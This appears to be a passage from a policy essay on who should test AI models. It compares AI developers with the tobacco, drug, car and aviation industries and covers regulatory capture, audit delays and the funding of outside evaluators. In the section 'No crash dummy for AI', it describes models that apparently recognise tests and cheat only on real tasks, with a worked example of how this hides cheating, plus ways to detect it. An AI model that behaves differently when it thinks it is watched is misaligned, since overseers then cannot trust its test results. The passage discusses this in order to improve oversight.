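Developers have a serious argument for keeping more of the work. Their staff know how a model was trained, can see its internal activity, and can change it and test it again the same day. Some of what they know should stay secret because it would help a thief or an attacker. Even critics accept part of this argument. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) wrote in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that critical research on technology companies' systems is nearly impossible unless the companies grant access. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, but they conclude that auditors with deep access should do the checking, rather than the companies themselves.

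Developers' access and skill are good reasons to let them run a test, but not to let them also choose the question, decide whether to publish, and judge the result. Drug companies know their compounds better than anyone, but the FDA still redoes their statistics. Confidentiality need not prevent outside review either, since companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers.

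A regulator can use a company's experts, but this has risks. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the safety checking on its behalf, although Williams and Scurrell cite aviation as an industry that doesn't take the manufacturer's word for safety. The regulator did this with Boeing's 737 Max, and two of those planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### How far AI resembles tobacco

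Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They went through the published records of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had written on AI ethics and had traceable funding, 19 had received money directly from a large technology company. Counting graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, raises the number to 32.

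Hiscott repeats the 97% as if it covered all 49 ethics faculty at these universities, but it covers only the 33 whose records were complete enough to judge. Of all 49, 65% had known ties. That is still a lot, but an old internship is a much weaker tie than a current grant, and the study didn't test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces in readers. They also accept that they can't prove intent, because no lawsuit has opened the technology companies' files, as happened with the tobacco companies.

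Some favor ending or sharply cutting universities' ties to the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would keep industry research and manage its bias, for example by making authors declare special access to data as well as funding. This seems the better policy for AI, because a ban on ties would cut outside researchers off from the models they most need to study.

Tobacco and oil companies answered calls for regulation by asking for more evidence, and Casper and colleagues argue that some opponents of AI regulation now do the same. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also point to a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy, which did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had company ties.

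Their best argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that weak evidence may be a reason to postpone limits on what developers can build, but it is also a reason to demand the information that would settle the question. They list fifteen rules for getting that information, including registering models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks. They think these rules would burden companies very little, and note that large developers already promise to do some of these things. But reports are useful only if someone reads them closely, which NHTSA failed to do with GM's.

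In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation to their interests. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles about three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. One recurring argument was that regulation stifles innovation, and a rarer one was that companies "are better placed to uncover problems". The University of Edinburgh, where part of the team is based, announced in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* that AI companies use techniques similar to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. That may be true, but the study doesn't show it, because the researchers didn't code articles about any other industry. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it can't show whether the influence changed any law.

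Unlike tobacco companies, several AI companies advertise the dangers of their product. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that executives talk about the end of civilization as a tactic, to make discrimination and deepfakes look minor and to present themselves as the only people who can control the technology. Kayser-Bril notes that executives who called for a pause in March 2023, including Elon Musk, did not pause their own work.

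That is a fair complaint about Musk, but it is weak evidence of a strategy. The Future of Life Institute organized the letter, and many of its best-known signers were academics. Warnings of extinction also invite regulation, which would be an odd thing for a company to want if it thought the warnings were false. Still, Kayser-Bril is right that a frightening result can be good advertising. A model that finds security flaws is alarming, but it is also worth a lot of money. A developer might therefore overstate some dangers and understate others, such as what its chatbot does to teenagers. Cigarette makers always had an interest in understating danger, but for AI somebody has to check which way the developer's interest lies for each piece of research.

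Tobacco is a close comparison for research on harms that an AI developer can't fix without losing its business. It is a poor comparison for most reliability work, because a developer can often fix a model and sell it, while tobacco companies had no safe cigarette to switch to. In one respect, chatbots' effects on people are harder for outsiders to study than smoking's were, because there is no public record as useful as death certificates were for smoking.

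### No crash dummy for AI

AI has no settled equivalent of a crash dummy, whose readings researchers can translate into a risk of injury. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mainly measured how capable the models were. A developer could raise its "safety" score on such a test just by building a more capable model.

Some models also show signs of recognizing that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the testers will see it cheat in only 2% of them (10% × 20%). If the next version cheats on real tasks just as often but recognizes 95% of tests, the figure falls to 0.5%. A published chart would show a fourfold improvement, although cheating on real tasks had not decreased.

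Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to spot tests during training without anyone intending it. Even an honest developer can therefore be misled by its own results. Drug researchers have a related problem when patients know which treatment they are getting, and they solve it with a placebo, but nobody can yet be sure of fooling a model in the same way. Testers can build tests out of real tasks, compare the results with records of ordinary use, and search the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a task as a test. Only the developer can see ordinary use and internal activity unless it shares them, so even the most skilled outsider needs its help.

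### Products that change every month

A pill contains the same molecule ten years after its trial, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. Careful trials take far longer than that. All three developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026.

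Medicine has the same difficulty. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the lag between a model's release and the date of the study that tested it. The median lag was 21 months for randomized trials and 3 months for preprints (papers posted before peer review). The average lag across all studies grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Part of that growth was inevitable, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and there were few older chatbots to test.

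Running a drug-style trial on every version of an AI model would either make releases very slow or produce results too late. It makes more sense to repeat quick tests on each version, use slower trials to check the quick tests, and put an expiry date on every result. Car safety rating programs already retire old tests, but only every few years.

### Who would pay the outsiders

Car insurers used claims data to decide what to test. AI insurers lack that data, and their losses may also follow a different pattern. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, like most car crashes, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that model fails everywhere at once in one year out of a hundred, the insurer will still pay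 an average of $10 million a year, but it will owe $1 billion in the year of the failure. An insurer facing that risk may prefer to exclude AI from its policies altogether, and it would then have no reason to build a test laboratory.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that they need access to the models and the developers' permission to test them. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such testing.

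*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluators can help with a test without controlling it. In a 2025 international exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's AI institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any of the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects the paper also examines, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, money or model access had at most partial independence. Twelve projects is a small sample, but the investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face break-in had the same problem despite having far more money.

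Adan and colleagues treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control, because the foundation can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but the evaluator still has to ask for the next grant. When a few foundations pay for most outside research, their choice of whom to support can also bias the field, as drug companies' funding did in cardiology. Stein and colleagues suggest paying outside auditors from a mix of public money and industry fees. A fee set by law would suit AI well, as long as the companies have no influence over who gets the money.
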